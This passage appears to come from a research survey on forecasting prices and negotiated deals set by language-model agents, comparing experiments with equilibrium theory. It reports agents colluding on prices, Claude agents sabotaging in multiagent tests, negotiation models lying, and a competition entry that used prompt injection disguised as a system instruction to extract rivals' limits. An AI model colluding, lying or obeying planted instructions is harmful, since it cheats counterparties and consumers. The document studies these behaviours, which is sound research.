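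Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language model with a Q-learning algorithm. Prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the algorithm had stopped learning and 8% above when it was still learning. The researchers attribute these low prices to the algorithm's inability to interpret the language model's signals. But the Q-learners had trained against other Q-learners, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that prices also collapse when two Q-learners from different training runs meet, so the low prices may be due more to the unfamiliar partner than to the type of algorithm.

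In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the effect of mixing models depended on which ones were mixed. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73, while markets that combined Claude with DeepSeek or GPT scored below the average of the models' separate results. None of the individual effects remains significant in the paper's main test after correction for the number of comparisons. The result for the four-model market is the most reliable, since it was almost the same in both batches of runs. For a market with two kinds of seller, a forecaster should first run each kind on its own, then check which one sets the higher opening price and whether it responds when undercut, because this is much more informative than the number of differences between them.

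### When every seller uses the same model

Equilibrium analysis assumes that sellers choose independently, so its forecast stays the same even if they all buy their agent from one vendor. In a simulation, sellers that share a model can start at the same price without communicating. Four Gemini sellers all opened at $3.00, and most markets that settled ended with all four prices identical to the cent.

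A shared starting point can leave sellers with low profits. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price settled at the opening level of $3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. On average, customers in the all-Gemini markets were worse off than under a monopoly, even though the sellers earned less than a monopoly would. The all-GPT markets did not settle on a stable price.

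Competing sellers may share a prompt as well as a model. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store offered ready-made pricing assistants, which competitors could both adopt. In their experiment, prices were highest when both agents had cautious prompts. They also excluded the agents' queries from model training, because a vendor that trained on its customers' data could pass information between competitors.

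Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents colluded, sabotaged and failed to coordinate. A Chinese account of this work, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), reports that agents built on the same model behaved very much alike and colluded on prices through public signals, without communicating directly. This is tacit collusion if the signals were only posted prices, but closer to price fixing if the agents could also announce their plans. The sandboxes described above would not predict collusion through announced plans, because they allow no messages. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had ways to communicate besides their prices and used them to collude. A forecast for a marketplace where agents can message each other should therefore not rely on price levels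 from markets where they can't.

### Which forecasts held

The direction of prices was easier to predict than their level, but even the direction depended on how large the change was and which model set the prices. Theory could predict only one ranking, and that required knowing who would lead.

| Forecast | Type | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Two impatient sellers charge $1.47** | Level | Held for DeepSeek-R1 ($1.47), failed for GPT-5 mini ($1.05) |
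| **Two patient sellers charge between $1.47 and $1.92** | Level | Held on average for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but the range is wide; GPT-5 mini charged $2.31 |
| **Sellers of identical products price near cost** | Level | Held for agents with summaries, failed for agents with full histories |
| **One impatient seller lowers the price** | Direction | Held for both models tested |
| **Poorer data for one seller lowers the price** | Direction | Held for both models, though not for the predicted reason |
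| **Telling agents to prefer early profit lowers the price** | Direction | Failed for GPT-4 |
| **The cautious prompt raises prices for another model too** | Direction | Held for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| **More sellers mean less collusion** | Direction | Failed from two to three sellers, held from three to five |
| **Mixing providers' models reduces collusion** | Direction | Failed on average, held with one model from each of four providers |
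| **Sellers with equal costs and products earn the same** | Ranking | Failed in all six two-model markets |
| **The price leader earns less than its followers** | Ranking | Held for Gemini against Claude and DeepSeek, failed against GPT |

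## Forecasting deals negotiated by language models

A pricing agent chooses one number per round, while a negotiating agent also has to decide what to say, when to concede and when to stop, often against someone who knows something it doesn't. Liang and Xu ran the best test of equilibrium forecasts for negotiated deals, because they computed the equilibrium for each version of their contract game and then had language models play it.

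### The contract game

The game comes from a 2015 paper by Feng, Lai and Lu. A buyer and a seller negotiate how many units the buyer will order and the total payment. Each unit costs the seller $30, and the buyer can resell it for $60. Demand averages 80 units in a strong market and 40 in a weak one, with a standard deviation of 10 in both, and unsold units are worth nothing. Only the buyer knows which market it faces, and the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing contracts for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree.

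An extra unit is worth its $30 cost only if the buyer has at least an even chance of selling it, so the best order is 80 units in the strong market and 40 in the weak one. The buyer can expect to sell about 76 units in the strong market and 36 in the weak one, which makes the possible surplus about $2,161 and $961 respectively.

In equilibrium, a buyer who goes first asks for a quantity that suits its market, and the seller accepts immediately. A seller who goes first proposes a contract that only a buyer with strong demand accepts. A buyer with weak demand makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

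The agents' prompts included the payoff formulas, both discount factors, the odds of each market and an instruction not to accept a loss, but did not explain the equilibrium strategy. In the main experiment, nine models each negotiated with a copy of themselves under 16 combinations of market, first mover and patience. With 15 repetitions of each combination, this made 2,160 negotiations. The other 7,680 negotiations paired different models or changed one feature of the set-up.

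### Agreement and quantities

The equilibrium forecast predicted well whether the agents would agree and how much they would trade. They agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before the cost of delay, compared with 100% for both in equilibrium. Orders averaged 74.3 units in the strong market, compared with 80 in equilibrium, and 41.0 in the weak market, compared with 39.6. These predictions were easy, though, because both sides could gain from a deal in every negotiation and the best quantity follows from costs and demand without any game theory.

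How buyers use their private information is harder to predict. In theory, a buyer with strong demand is tempted to imitate one with weak demand to pay less. The agents' behaviour partly fits this. In the strong market, 39% of orders were more than 5% too small and only 1.4% were more than 5% too large. A language model that classified the buyers' private reasoning also found far more imitation among buyers with strong demand. But imitation was rarest when the buyer was impatient, which is when theory predicts the most imitation. Miscalculation may explain some of the small orders, since the weakest models ordered 70.5 units on average and the flagship models 77.7.

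### Why the talks took longer

The agents needed 2.98 rounds on average to reach a deal. Liang and Xu attribute the delay to the sellers' opening offers, which averaged 60.5 units. That quantity suits neither market, since a contract for 60 units realises 83% of the possible surplus in the strong market and 62% in the weak one. Buyers who went first asked for 77.8 units in the strong market and 41.6 in the weak one, close to the best quantity for each.

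Yet negotiations took 2.97 rounds on average when the buyer opened and 2.99 when the seller did, so badly chosen quantities cannot explain most of the delay. The agents were probably haggling over the payment, which does not happen in equilibrium because each side can work out what the other will accept.

With the discount factors in the prompts, the agents kept 66.2% of the possible surplus after delay, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. A firm would rarely lose that much, because language models exchange offers within seconds, and Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. But the agents were told to maximise discounted profit, and they only sped up a little when delay reduced profit more. They took 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9 and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. When the prompts didn't mention discounting, they took 4.02 rounds and reached equally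 efficient deals.

### Contracts that lose money

The weakest tier's loss rate of 19.2% is an average of three very different models. One side made a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's deals, 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's and 2.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The first two are the only models in the study that don't reason before they answer, and none of the other seven had a loss rate above 2.9%. The two non-reasoning models are also the oldest, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning or age made the difference.

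One buyer in the weak market proposed to pay $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this would leave it a small profit. Selling every unit would have brought in only $2,400, and its expected revenue was $2,161. Sellers only have to compare the payment with their costs, and they accepted a loss less often, in 1.4% of deals compared with 5.1% for buyers.

A forecaster using a quantal response model could have predicted some losses. But the model has no term for how difficult each side's arithmetic is, so the forecaster would still have to measure the loss rates in a simulation. If a firm has ordinary software check every contract before it becomes binding, the equilibrium forecast of zero losses would be correct for that firm.

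### Patience and the split

Equilibrium analysis makes its most precise forecasts about how the parties divide the surplus, and these were its least accurate:

| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share with LLM agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **0.9** | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| **0.9** | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| **0.7** | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
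| **0.4** | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |

A large difference in patience moved the split in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. A moderate difference, created by lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7, should have halved the buyer's share but had no effect. The pull towards an even split resembles how people play the ultimatum game, though agents that can't work out the equilibrium might also settle near one.

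Making the first offer hardly mattered either, even though the models were told in their prompts that the proposer gets the larger share. Buyers got 54.1% when they went first and 52.8% when they didn't.

In Liang and Xu's analysis, patience, capability tier, type of market and who moved first together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and Liang and Xu call it the strongest influence on the split. However, the analysis left out the provider. The average share varied by 31 points between patience settings and by 30 points between providers, so the two mattered about equally in self-play.

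### Why the provider mattered more than capability

In self-play, the buyer and the seller are equally capable, so there is no obvious reason for a better model to favour either side. The split then depends on how differently a model plays the two roles. Models from one provider may share these differences because they were trained similarly, though the study does not identify the cause. The average buyer share rose with capability, from 45.8% in the weakest tier to 61.1% among the flagships, but this was mostly due to Alibaba's Qwen models, whose buyers got 52.7%, 66.8% and 91.4%. In the other two families, the share stayed between 38% and 54%.

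Liang and Xu also matched the three flagships with each other. This table combines those results with self-play and gives the buyer's share of the surplus:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

The paper describes Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairs, partly because it averaged a 66.7% share as a buyer, compared with 60.2% for Qwen. But Gemini's average, unlike Qwen's, includes deals with Qwen as the seller, and Qwen was the worst seller, giving away a lot to every buyer. Qwen was also the best buyer, since it got the largest share against any given seller.

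These figures are more regular than the paper suggests when it concludes that bargaining power depends on the pairing. Suppose a forecaster has tested the models only against GPT-5.2. As a buyer, Gemini gets 16.4 points more than GPT-5.2 does from the same seller. As a seller, Qwen concedes 28.5 points more than GPT-5.2 does to the same buyer. Adding both to the 37.9% for two copies of GPT-5.2 predicts that Gemini will get 82.8% when it buys from Qwen, and the actual result was 79.0%. The same method predicts the other three results that don't involve GPT-5.2 to within 6 points, while the equilibrium forecast is 45.2% for all nine pairings.

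Within one family, the more capable model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when buying from the smaller GPT-5-mini, and conceded only 35.2% when selling to it. Stronger agents also got better terms in Anthropic's Project Deal. The study that tested GPT-5.2 compared models from different providers only when both were flagships, so it shows that equally advanced models can get very different terms. It does not show that differences between providers matter more than a large gap in capability.

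### Buyers and sellers with unequal models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested larger gaps, using older models. Their agents negotiated the prices of 50 real products, spanning vehicles, electronics and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. Each of the nine models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

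The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's model did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the sellers' results differed by 14.9 points. The flagship table has a similar pattern, mainly because Qwen is a weak seller. Changing the seller moves the buyer's share by 25 to 32 points, and changing the buyer moves it by 18 to 25.

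Zhu and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that bigger models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on completed sales but closed relatively few deals. GPT-4.1 earned the most total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. A forecast of which seller will do best therefore has to account for failed deals as well as the profit on completed ones.

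Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, although the sellers could not see the budget and the buyers were told to get the lowest possible price. This is partly because a buyer with a small budget can't accept a high price. But the researchers also observed that buyers with large budgets gave in sooner. A rational buyer would treat the budget as a limit, not as a guide to what the product is worth. People may therefore get a better price by giving such an agent a limit below their real one.

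### Choosing the agent's patience

Principals can set their agent's patience in the same way. In Rubinstein's model, extra patience raises a player's share without delaying the deal, because agreement is immediate. A principal should therefore tell its agent to be as patient as possible, even if the principal is in a hurry.

Liang and Xu checked this by giving one agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 while its counterpart stayed at 0.9. They then calculated what the principal would earn at its own, real discount factor:

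| Principal's real discount factor | Best setting for sellers | Best setting for buyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **0.9** | 0.9 for all nine models | 0.9 for four models, a lower number for five |
| **0.7** | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

The theoretical advice was good for sellers and poor for buyers. With a real discount factor of 0.9, a buyer using GPT-5-mini earned about $234 more per negotiation when the prompt gave it as 0.7. The earlier results suggest one reason. When the buyer's discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the talks shortened from 3.39 to 3.09 rounds, but the buyer's average share did not change.

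The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings and measured its advantage on the same data. Each agent's prompt also contained the other's discount factor, but in a real negotiation the other side would have no reason to believe a number that a principal can choose freely. The experiment did not let both principals choose, which would be a game in itself.

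### What the agents say

Standard bargaining models usually leave out non-binding messages. Liang and Xu tested whether such messages matter by repeating the main experiment with numerical offers only. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, the share of surplus captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and negotiations took slightly longer. The differences between providers remained, so persuasive language can't be their only cause.

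Some models nevertheless got quite different results without messages. GPT-5-mini's average buyer share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro shifted in favour of sellers. Five of the nine models showed no detectable change. The payoffs are the same with and without messages, so they can't be used to predict which models' results will change or in which direction.

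In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran a negotiation competition at MIT in which each entrant wrote a prompt that had to work in any role. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the entries differed mainly in the wording of their prompts. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports more than 180,000 negotiations, with entrants from over 40 countries. Entrants could first practise on the sale of a used lamp, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. In the final round robin, the agents negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the joint value it created, the impression it made and its speed.

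Warm agents, which were friendly and showed empathy, generally did better than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals. Dominant agents sometimes got excellent terms but also caused more breakdowns. For example, an agent that gets 70% of the surplus but closes only half its deals would average 35%, while one that settles for half the surplus and closes nine deals in ten would average 45%. An entry called "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to use ruthless tactics, claimed little value because other agents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport first and then get as much value as possible from the deal, did well.

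These results are correlations. Entrants chose their own style, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Curhan also told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it needs the deal.

Still, walking away from a rude but profitable offer makes no sense in a standard bargaining model. People do something similar when they reject low offers in the ultimatum game, but these agents were not instructed to care about respect. The prompt for NegoMate, the overall winner, made it analyse its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation. This was another advantage that equilibrium analysis leaves out, because it assumes that all players have already done this preparation.

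The entry "Inject+Voss" used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the other agent inside a message. The message looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one. It promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers, and many agents complied. Bargaining theory assumes that players reveal private information only if it benefits them, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about failed deals depends on that assumption. An analyst could add this trick to the game as an action that sometimes exposes the other side's limit, but would have to estimate its success rate from experiments.

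That rate will also depend on the model, as it did for planted instructions in the Magentic Marketplace simulation. GPT-4o-mini was the least reliable of the nine models in Liang and Xu's experiments. The competition shows which tactics a forecaster should test on current models, but not how well they will work.

### Similar totals, different behaviour

An AI agent can match people's results without negotiating as they do. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. The players take turns proposing trades, three each, and keep their gains.

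The researchers could not practically compute an equilibrium for this game, so they compared results with the highest total gain that leaves nobody worse off. In the three-colour version, groups of people reached 59% of that gain and groups of GPT-4o agents reached 62%.

The proposals behind these totals differed greatly. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, up to five chips for one, and many of its proposals would have brought it little or no gain. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them.

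The total gain from a trade doesn't show how generous one player was to the other. Suppose both players value green chips at $0.50, but the first values blue chips at $0.20 and the second values them at $0.90. If the first player trades five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second gains $2.00. If the first accepts only two green chips for the same five blue ones, the first gains nothing and the second gains $3.50. The total gain is $3.50 in both cases.

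The purpose-built program is a tougher player. It assigns a probability to every combination of values the other players might have, rules out combinations that contradict their decisions, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The other players often rejected its proposals, yet groups of these programs reached 74% to 80% of the maximum, the highest result in every version of the game.

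Each group contained only one kind of player, so nobody knows what would have happened in mixed groups. GPT-4o would probably have done badly against the program, because it volunteered the kind of trade the program seeks. A forecaster who substituted GPT-4o for human traders because their totals matched could badly mispredict the split in a mixed market.

Newer models can create more joint value than trained people. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on negotiation cases from a business-school course. In a job negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a scale of joint value. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.960, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also did significantly better than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and GPT-4.1 (0.805) did significantly worse. Adding a program that tracked both sides' interests and planned each round helped the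 weaker models most. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students.

The comparison favours the models somewhat, because the researchers had used the same case to screen out models that could not complete it. Joint value in self-play is also weak evidence of how a model would do against a person. *PieArena* reports that, in separate negotiations between students and AI agents, GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had just finished the course.

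Its measures of conduct again varied by provider. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32%, while xAI's models had rates in the single or low double digits. A firm that is liable for what its agent says would also need to forecast how often the agent will lie, which it can't do from an equilibrium of the payoff table.

### Will better models close the gap?

If departures from equilibrium are just mistakes, they should disappear as models improve. Liang and Xu's three tiers allow a direct check:

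| | Equilibrium | Weakest tier | Middle tier | Flagships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agreement** | 100% | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| **Surplus before delay** | 100% | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% |
| **Loss-making deals** | 0% | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| **Rounds to agreement** | 1.25 | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 |
| **Surplus after delay** | 96.4% | 65.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% |
| **Buyer's share** | 45.2% | 45.8% | 53.4% | 61.1% |

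The objection holds for the first three rows. Better models make fewer arithmetic errors and leave less value unused. But they take longer, and after subtracting the value lost to delay, the flagship models did no better than the weakest tier. With better models, the buyer's share also moved away from the equilibrium. The weakest tier's average is close to the equilibrium mostly by accident, since its individual results varied the most.

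Speed depends on more than capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the weakest tier, kept 79.3% of the surplus after delay, while the flagship Qwen3-Max kept only 50.8%. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations without changing the split. Delay may therefore shrink if developers or principals aim for speed, but the comparison across tiers does not suggest that it will shrink without that effort.

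Other studies disagree about how much negotiation improves as models do. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models stuck to extreme positions regardless of their bargaining power, whereas people adapted. The students' results in *PieArena* suggest that better models do negotiate better, but not consistently, since GPT-5.2 scored 0.924 in the job negotiation, lower than the older GPT-5.

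Even a perfect reasoner might not play the equilibrium. With discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9, the equilibrium gives the buyer 13% of the surplus. The buyer should accept so little only if it expects the seller to hold out for the rest. The sellers in these experiments conceded 40% on average, so a buyer that knows this does better by asking for more. More capable agents may therefore become better at exploiting each other's habits without coming closer to the equilibrium split.

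Forecasters can expect loss-making deals and wasted surplus to become rarer with each generation of models, but they need to measure how each new generation splits the surplus. A simple test of whether new models play the equilibrium is to make the buyer less patient, lowering its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 while the seller's stays at 0.9. If they do, the buyer's share should fall from 51% to 25%.

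## Finding the equilibrium of a simulated game

Firms that use language models to bargain must choose strategically which agent to send, even if the models never divide a surplus the way bargaining theory predicts. A firm that keeps getting poor terms can change its model or rewrite its prompt, and its counterparts can do the same in response. Forecasters can use empirical game-theoretic analysis to predict where this switching will stop. They run existing agents against each other, record what each one earns, and solve the game in which a player's only decision is which agent to use. In this empirical game, the strategies are whole agents and the payoffs are estimated from simulated matches.

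Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2025), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the method to around 2000. A group at IBM was an early user, applying it to pricing and bidding games with up to 20 software agents and three strategies.

Simulation provides payoffs that can't be written as a formula, such as what a seller earns when its agent haggles for eight rounds with a buyer that miscalculates. Wellman and colleagues consider simulation alone too flexible, because almost any outcome can occur with some set of agents. Game theory gives a reason to expect only the combinations of agents that are in equilibrium, meaning that no principal would want to switch agents while the others keep theirs.

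The result is an equilibrium in principals' choices of which models and prompts to adopt. The analysis takes the agents' habits as given, so their moves in the game can be far from equilibrium, as in the quantity game that Yao and colleagues ran.

### The steps

1. Choose the candidates. Each one is a complete agent, with its model, prompt, memory and tools.
2. Simulate every pairing many times, including each agent against a copy of itself.
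3. Average the payoffs and enter them in a table.
4. Solve the table for a Nash equilibrium, which may be a single agent or a mixture of several.
5. Measure deviation gains, meaning how much a principal could gain by switching alone. For agents already in the table, these should be zero.
6. Look for a new agent that earns more against the equilibrium than the agents in it do. If there is one, add it, simulate the missing pairings and go back to step 3.

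The search ends when no new agent offers a worthwhile gain. With language models, a new agent can be as simple as another prompt. Researchers at DeepMind automated the search in 2017 by combining this kind of analysis with reinforcement learning.

### Tough, soft and firm but fair

Suppose many firms negotiate with each other in random pairs, and each firm uses either a tough agent or a soft one. Simulations give these average payoffs per negotiation, in thousands of dollars:

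| | Against tough | Against soft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tough earns** | 1 | 8 |
| **Soft earns** | 3 | 5 |

If everyone uses the soft agent, a firm that switches to the tough agent earns 8 instead of 5. If everyone uses the tough agent, a firm that switches to the soft agent earns 3 instead of 1. The equilibrium must therefore include both agents. Let t be the share of firms using the tough agent. On average, the tough agent earns t + 8(1 − t) = 8 − 7t, and the soft agent earns 3t + 5(1 − t) = 5 − 2t. These are equal when t = 0.6, so in equilibrium 60% of firms use the tough agent, and both agents earn 3.8. Every firm would be better off if all of them used the soft agent and earned 5, but then each would gain by switching to the tough agent.

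Now somebody writes a prompt for a firm-but-fair agent, and new simulations fill in the rest of the table:

| | Against tough | Against soft | Against firm-but-fair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tough earns** | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| **Soft earns** | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| **Firm-but-fair earns** | 3 | 6 | 5.5 |

Against the old mixture, the new firm-but-fair agent earns 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2. Everyone else earns 3.8, so the deviation gain is 0.4 and the old mixture is no longer an equilibrium. If everyone uses firm-but-fair, each firm earns 5.5. A firm that switched alone would earn only 4 with tough or 4.5 with soft, so everyone using firm-but-fair is an equilibrium. Adding one prompt has therefore raised the forecast from 3.8 to 5.5 per negotiation.

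The market would also tend to reach this equilibrium. Suppose 10% of firms have adopted firm-but-fair and the rest still use tough and soft in the old proportions. Firm-but-fair then earns 4.33, soft 3.87 and tough 3.82. In replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, each agent's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average payoff. Under that rule, firm-but-fair eventually takes over the whole market.

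A ranking based on the equilibrium can differ from a tournament ranking. Averaged over all three opponents, firm-but-fair earns 4.8, tough 4.3 and soft 4.2, so tough comes second. Once everyone uses firm-but-fair, a firm loses 1.5 by switching to tough and 1.0 by switching to soft, so soft comes second. Tough does better in the tournament because its average includes games against soft opponents, and no firm plays soft at the equilibrium.

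### One wrong cell

Each payoff is an average over a limited number of simulations, and an error in one payoff can change which equilibria the forecaster finds. Suppose that half of the new agent's negotiations with a tough agent fail and the other half earn it 6, for a true average of 3. The forecaster simulates this pairing 20 times. If only seven negotiations succeed, the estimate is 2.1, and the new agent seems to earn 0.6 × 2.1 + 2.4 = 3.66 against the old mixture. Since this is less than 3.8, the old mixture still seems to be an equilibrium, and the forecaster has two equilibria with very different payoffs.

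Seven or fewer successes would occur by chance in 13% of such samples. With 200 simulations, the chance of making this mistake falls below one in a thousand. The other equilibrium is harder to overturn, because the error in a single cell would have to exceed 1.

False equilibria of this kind are common in small samples. Wellman and colleagues generated 100 random auction games with 27 combinations of strategies each. With 100 simulations per combination, they still found many false equilibria, which gradually disappeared as they ran more simulations.

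Deviation gains are less sensitive to payoff errors than the equilibrium itself. A deviation gain is the difference between two average payoffs, so if no payoff in the table is off by more than 0.1, the gain is off by at most 0.2. In the example, the new agent's gain of 0.4 would still be positive. Nie and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, and show that a tiny change in the payoffs can make a solver select a very different equilibrium. A forecaster should therefore report how much a principal could gain by leaving the predicted equilibrium, with a margin of error.

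Bootstrapping is one way to get that margin. For every pairing, the forecaster draws a new sample of the same size from the recorded results, with repeats allowed, which produces a slightly different table. The original equilibrium usually has a positive deviation gain in the new table. Repeating the process shows how large the gain might really be.

Wellman and colleagues give an example in which two bidders offer either 30% or 70% of what an item is worth to them. They simulate each combination 20 times and test an equilibrium in which each bidder chooses 30% with a probability of 35%. Across 50 bootstrap resamples of the payoff table, the equilibrium's deviation gain averaged 0.24, with a 95% limit of 0.72. The true gain was only 0.01. The bootstrap was much more informative here than a worst-case formula, which allowed for payoff errors of up to 5.63, more than any payoff in the estimated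 table.

Adjusting for luck can reduce the number of simulations needed. In a computer supply-chain tournament, where one run took seven hours of processor time, researchers corrected each agent's payoff for the strength of demand in that run. This cut the number of runs needed by up to half. A forecaster can make a similar correction in bargaining when one agent happens to draw more valuable deals than another.

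### The Michigan bargaining study

Gabriel Smithline, Chris Mascioli, Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman applied the method to language models in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (2025). In their study, two agents divide a set of items that each values differently. For example, if one agent values a hat at 6 and two books at 2 each, while the other values the hat at 2 and the books at 4 each, giving the hat to the first and the books to the second creates a total value of 14. Giving everything to either agent creates only 10.

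The candidates were nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple scripted strategies. The researchers estimated the payoff table, found its equilibria, and measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping. They then judged each agent at an equilibrium by its regret (what a principal loses by using it), the joint gain, and whether either side would rather have had the other's items.

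OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of joint gain and fairness, and were also the hardest to exploit.

A rigid scripted opponent called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. An earlier study of trained agents, *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes a strategy of the same name. It never accepts an offer and only proposes divisions that give it the highest possible payoff, so the other side can accept what is left or get nothing. Principals can gain by making their own agents rigid if most agents in a market give in to such demands, just as tough can invade a market of soft agents in the worked example, but not if most agents walk away, as many did from ruthless opponents in the MIT competition. A hardliner takes almost no compute to simulate, so it belongs on every list of candidate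 strategies.

The researchers also varied the amount of strategic guidance in the prompts. Models made fewer blatant mistakes with more guidance, so analysts should treat two prompts for the same model as separate candidates. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rankings are weak evidence about current models. The method still applies, but analysts have to estimate the table again.

When one side gets a better agent, the other side may not benefit. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, presented in 2026, covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more of it from weaker agents. The same pattern appears in the worked example, where two firms with soft agents earn 5 each. If one switches to a firm-but-fair agent, the total rises from 10 to 10.5, but the other firm's payoff falls to 4.5. If the other firm switches too,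 both earn 5.5.

### Choosing a model as a move in a game

Mammadli and colleagues describe a base game, in which language models choose actions such as prices or bids, and a higher-level game, in which each principal chooses which model to use. The best model varied by game. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most in a quantity-setting game, while the much smaller Granite 4.1 3B did best in Chicken and in an auction.

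It may not be an equilibrium for every principal to adopt the model with the best average result, because one of them could gain by switching to another model. Granite 4.1 3B came first in Chicken because it always swerved and so never crashed into the models that drove straight. But if every principal adopted it, one of them could switch to the 8-billion-parameter version, which almost always drives straight, and win nearly every round.

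Principals also care about what a model costs to run. When Mammadli and colleagues gave payoff and cost equal weight, Llama 3.1 8B moved into first place in the quantity game. But equal weighting is a strong assumption. For a supply contract worth thousands of dollars, the cost of running the model hardly matters, and a forecaster should subtract it from the profit.

A principal usually cannot see which model the other side is using, or what a different model would have earned. Mammadli and colleagues tested several programs that choose a model each round and learn from the results. The best one estimates each model's payoff and favours those that have done well, while still trying the others. In the quantity game, it scored 47.7 out of 100 after costs over 300 rounds, compared with 72.6 for always using Llama 3.1 8B. A principal who knew the opponent's model in advance would have scored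 80.7. Each match-up was run only once, so the exact scores are uncertain, but learning from one's own results was clearly slow. Real principals who learn this way may take a long time to reach an adoption equilibrium.

### One model that advises many players

The analysis so far assumes that each principal chooses independently. But if thousands of firms follow the advice of the same language model, its provider influences all of their decisions at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the providers as the players. In its model, each provider tells its clients what to do, the clients always obey, and the provider wants its clients to do as well as possible on average.

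In a game played once, shared advice can change the equilibrium only if a provider advises more than one role in the same interaction, such as both buyers and sellers rather than buyers alone.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma with two providers. Each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 5 and the defector loses nothing. Without shared advice, everyone defects and loses 4. If the large provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and the small provider advises 10%, there is only one equilibrium. The large provider tells all its clients to cooperate, and the small one tells all its clients to defect.

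The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they lose 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 on average. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators and lose only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. In a pricing game, cooperation means holding a high price. A provider that advised most sellers could therefore raise the prices customers pay, even without repeated play or any threat of retaliation.

This result may not last, because clients have a good reason to move to the small provider. With these payoffs, the result holds only while the large provider keeps at least 60% of the clients. Below that, the small provider's clients meet each other so often that telling them all to defect is no longer the provider's best advice. Shaki and colleagues acknowledge that clients may switch, but keep the shares fixed in their model.

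The forecast becomes much less precise when the game is repeated. Shaki and colleagues prove that a version of the folk theorem holds for sufficiently patient providers, so a wide range of outcomes can last. This is true even though a provider may notice that too many players are defecting without being able to tell which competitor advised them. The paper also describes a possible future in which providers plan for all their clients together, whereas developers currently train models mainly to help each user individually.

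### Where the forecast can fail

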